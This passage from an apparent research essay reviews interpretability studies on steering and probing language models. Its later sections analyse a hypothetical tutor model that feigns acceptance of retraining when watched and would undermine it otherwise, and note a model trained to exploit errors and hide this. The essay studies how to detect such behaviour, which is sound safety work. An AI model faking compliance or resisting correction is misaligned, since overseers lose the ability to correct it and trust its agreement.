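| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

For sparse autoencoders, choosing the feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples, instead of the one whose label matched, raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The best single-direction steering method was trained to detect and steer at the same time. Training only for steering gave the worst result of all, so optimising a vector for an effect doesn't guarantee that effect on new prompts.

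Features that are easier to understand don't necessarily steer much better either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with Wu and colleagues' scoring method.

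The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.298. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The association was strongest, at 0.54, for the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative for those with 520 or more.

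Wang and colleagues then strengthened each feature and selected features by how much this changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by about 52 per cent over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, interpretability was no longer associated with how well a feature steered the model. A clearly labelled "authority" feature is therefore not an especially good candidate for controlling whom a model obeys.

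### When an intervention confirms the wrong label

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with the feature, but this check can mislead. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested published features for Llama 3.1 8B. Some matched their labels. For example, a coffee feature was active on English, German and Japanese texts about coffee, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

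Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote words like "casket". Reading and steering agreed, but both results reflected the letters rather than the meaning. A researcher who tested the feature only on sentences about coffee might have concluded that both results confirmed the label. A feature could be mislabelled "authority" in the same way if every test prompt used the word "expert".

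The strength used to steer a feature can also make its effect misleading. When Ronge and colleagues gave the model the words "My favorite sport is", a tennis feature at strength 1 changed its answer from baseball to soccer, and the model mentioned tennis only at strength 2. Another feature was active on 93.88 per cent of tokens, although its label, "references to accountability and oversight in institutional settings", suggests a link to corrigibility. They chose examples rather than sampling features systematically, so their results don't show how common such failures are. They argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern if developers want to use these methods for safety.

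### What a model encodes and what it does

A model may also appear to have information that it doesn't use. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 medical messages to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked it to identify those that needed action. Physicians had judged 144 of the messages hazardous. The model flagged 65 of these, or 45 per cent, while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers call this a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

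That figure is too precise, because an AUROC and a detection rate measure different things, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. The keyword search also missed many warnings in the model's replies, and a better one raised the model's measured detection rate to 73 per cent.

The probe may also have detected who wrote each message. One physician wrote half of the messages for the study, and that half contained 132 of the 144 hazards. Most of the harmless messages came from real patients. A classifier that recognised only which half a message came from would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe scored 0.96 at the earliest layer, where an average over all tokens probably reflects little more than word choice. A fairer test would score the probe only on the physician's messages.

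The attempts to correct the missed hazards are informative even if the probe's score is inflated. The table gives results for Qwen and Steerling-8B, a model designed to pass its computation through labelled concepts. Each of the two difference directions is the average activation for hazards Qwen caught minus the average for those it missed.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
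|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 hazard features from an autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction at layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

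In Steerling, changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones. In Qwen, neither the autoencoder features nor random features had any effect, so the intervention itself may have been too weak. The difference directions helped, but they corrected at most a quarter of the missed hazards. The figures also exclude the harmless messages, on which the same intervention might have caused false alarms.

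The direction at layer 23 had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction separating hazardous from harmless messages. Recognising a hazard and reporting it may therefore depend on partly different states. Similarly, a tutor might represent the metallurgist's expertise accurately without that representation determining whether it accepts "rhenium".

### When giving way is warranted

Even if a direction reliably controlled whether the tutor gives way, that would not show whether the tutor was right to do so. Giving way is learning if the tutor had good reason to trust the metallurgist, and misplaced deference if it didn't.

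Suppose the question has four options, and the tutor gives tungsten a probability of 0.6, rhenium 0.2, and the others 0.1 each. A source says rhenium. If the source is right a share r of the time and its mistakes fall equally on the other three options, the odds of rhenium over tungsten become

(0.2 × r) / (0.6 × (1 − r) / 3) = r / (1 − r)

The tutor should therefore switch if r, the proportion of the time the source is right, is more than half. If r is 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of rhenium, and switching is reasonable even though the source is wrong this time. If r is 0.4, tungsten is still the better answer. A model could switch in both cases with very similar activations. Those activations can contain the model's estimate of r, but the true value depends on the source.

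Two people could also send the tutor the same message, one a real metallurgist and the other a pupil pretending to be one. The model would receive the same tokens and have the same activations in both cases, so no probe could tell the senders apart. The tutor may be equally justified in believing both, even though only the metallurgist deserves the trust.

Researchers could determine what was correct without looking at activations, by calculating it in the puzzle study and by relying on physicians' judgement in the medical study. Researchers studying deference can sometimes do the same. Shapira and colleagues stated each source's past accuracy in some of their prompts, so it is possible to calculate how much a model should update. But in most experiments, researchers tell the model only that the speaker is a physician or a professor, and people can reasonably disagree about how much weight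 that deserves. Without a standard for how much the model should update, a developer can't use evidence that caving and useful updating share weights to determine how much of the shared mechanism to remove.

Calculation helps even less with changes to a model's goals, where the right response depends on who is entitled to decide. Researchers have to set that rule themselves, for instance by stipulating that the school has this right and the pupil doesn't. They can then test whether a signal matches that rule.

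### Acceptance for show

Labeling examples by what the model did creates another difficulty. Imagine two versions of the tutor agree to help with the retraining. One would cooperate even if nobody checked. The other agrees only because someone is watching and would undermine the change if it could. If the label is "agreed", both count as acceptance.

Suppose a share q of the agreements are for show. The difference in means between agreeing and refusing is then

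D = (1 − q) × (willing agreement − refusal) + q × (agreement for show − refusal)

where each term stands for an average activation. This direction mixes the two kinds and can't reveal q. The covariance correction makes matters worse. Any difference between willing agreement and agreement for show counts as variation within the "agreed" class, so S⁻¹D tends to give it less weight. A better detector of agreement may thus be a worse detector of insincere agreement.

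Sadeghi and Becker ran into a milder form of this problem. They wanted a direction for "unknown", and labelled a trivia question unknown if none of six answers from the model was correct. But the models often declined to answer, and the questions they declined made up 68 to 92 per cent of the "unknown" class. The direction therefore mostly separated questions a model would decline from those it would get right, which isn't the same as separating what it doesn't know from what it does.

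Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often where they had given wrong answers inconsistently, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had repeated the same wrong answer. It rarely produced a correct answer. Steering in random directions had a much weaker effect, but it also affected the inconsistent answers more in all three models, which suggests that weakly held answers are easier to disturb in general. A direction for caving could likewise seem to work because it disturbs answers the model was already likely to change.

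Researchers could look at later behaviour, such as the quality of the training examples the tutor writes. This would catch a tutor that agrees and then does poor work, though poor work can also come from lack of skill. A tutor that cooperates whenever it expects a check would still go undetected.

### How better tests could narrow the question

Causal tests can still show whether a signal affects the right decisions. Researchers could give a model the same claim from a source that is right 90 per cent of the time and from one that is right 40 per cent, then remove a proposed deference direction. If the model stopped following the unreliable source but kept learning from the reliable one, the direction would be a good candidate for misplaced deference. The result would depend on the researchers' standard for when a change is warranted. It might also hide individual failures, since steering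 vectors can work on average while pushing many examples the wrong way. And a direction that makes a model agree more often might increase outward agreement without making the model accept the claim.

Transfer tests can rule out some simpler explanations. If a direction concerns unwarranted trust in general, one learned from medical claims should also work on claims about law or chemistry. To test whether a model is only pretending to agree, researchers could train a probe on tasks where they secretly check what the model does, then apply it to requests about retraining. The probe might still succeed because of something else both settings share, such as a mention of monitoring. If it fails, a common state could still exist, because the probe may have relied on details of the first setting.

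Researchers can get labels more directly by training models to have a known disposition. They could train one copy of the tutor to always cooperate with retraining, and another to cooperate only when the prompt says someone will check. They would then compare the copies on prompts where both agree to retraining in the same words. The label comes from how each copy was trained, so it doesn't depend on what the model does in the test. The audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 used a related approach, since the developers knew they had trained the model to exploit errors and hide that it was doing so.

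Such a comparison has its own confounds. A probe might detect traces of the fine-tuning instead of the disposition, so researchers would need several pairs of models trained on different data, and control pairs that differ in some unrelated habit. Training might also teach the models to respond only to the word "check", much as models trained on the instruction hierarchy learned shortcuts for telling roles apart. Passing these controls would show only that the probe detects a disposition the researchers trained into the model. A model that came to agree for show during ordinary training might represent that disposition differently, and researchers would have no labels to check the probe against.
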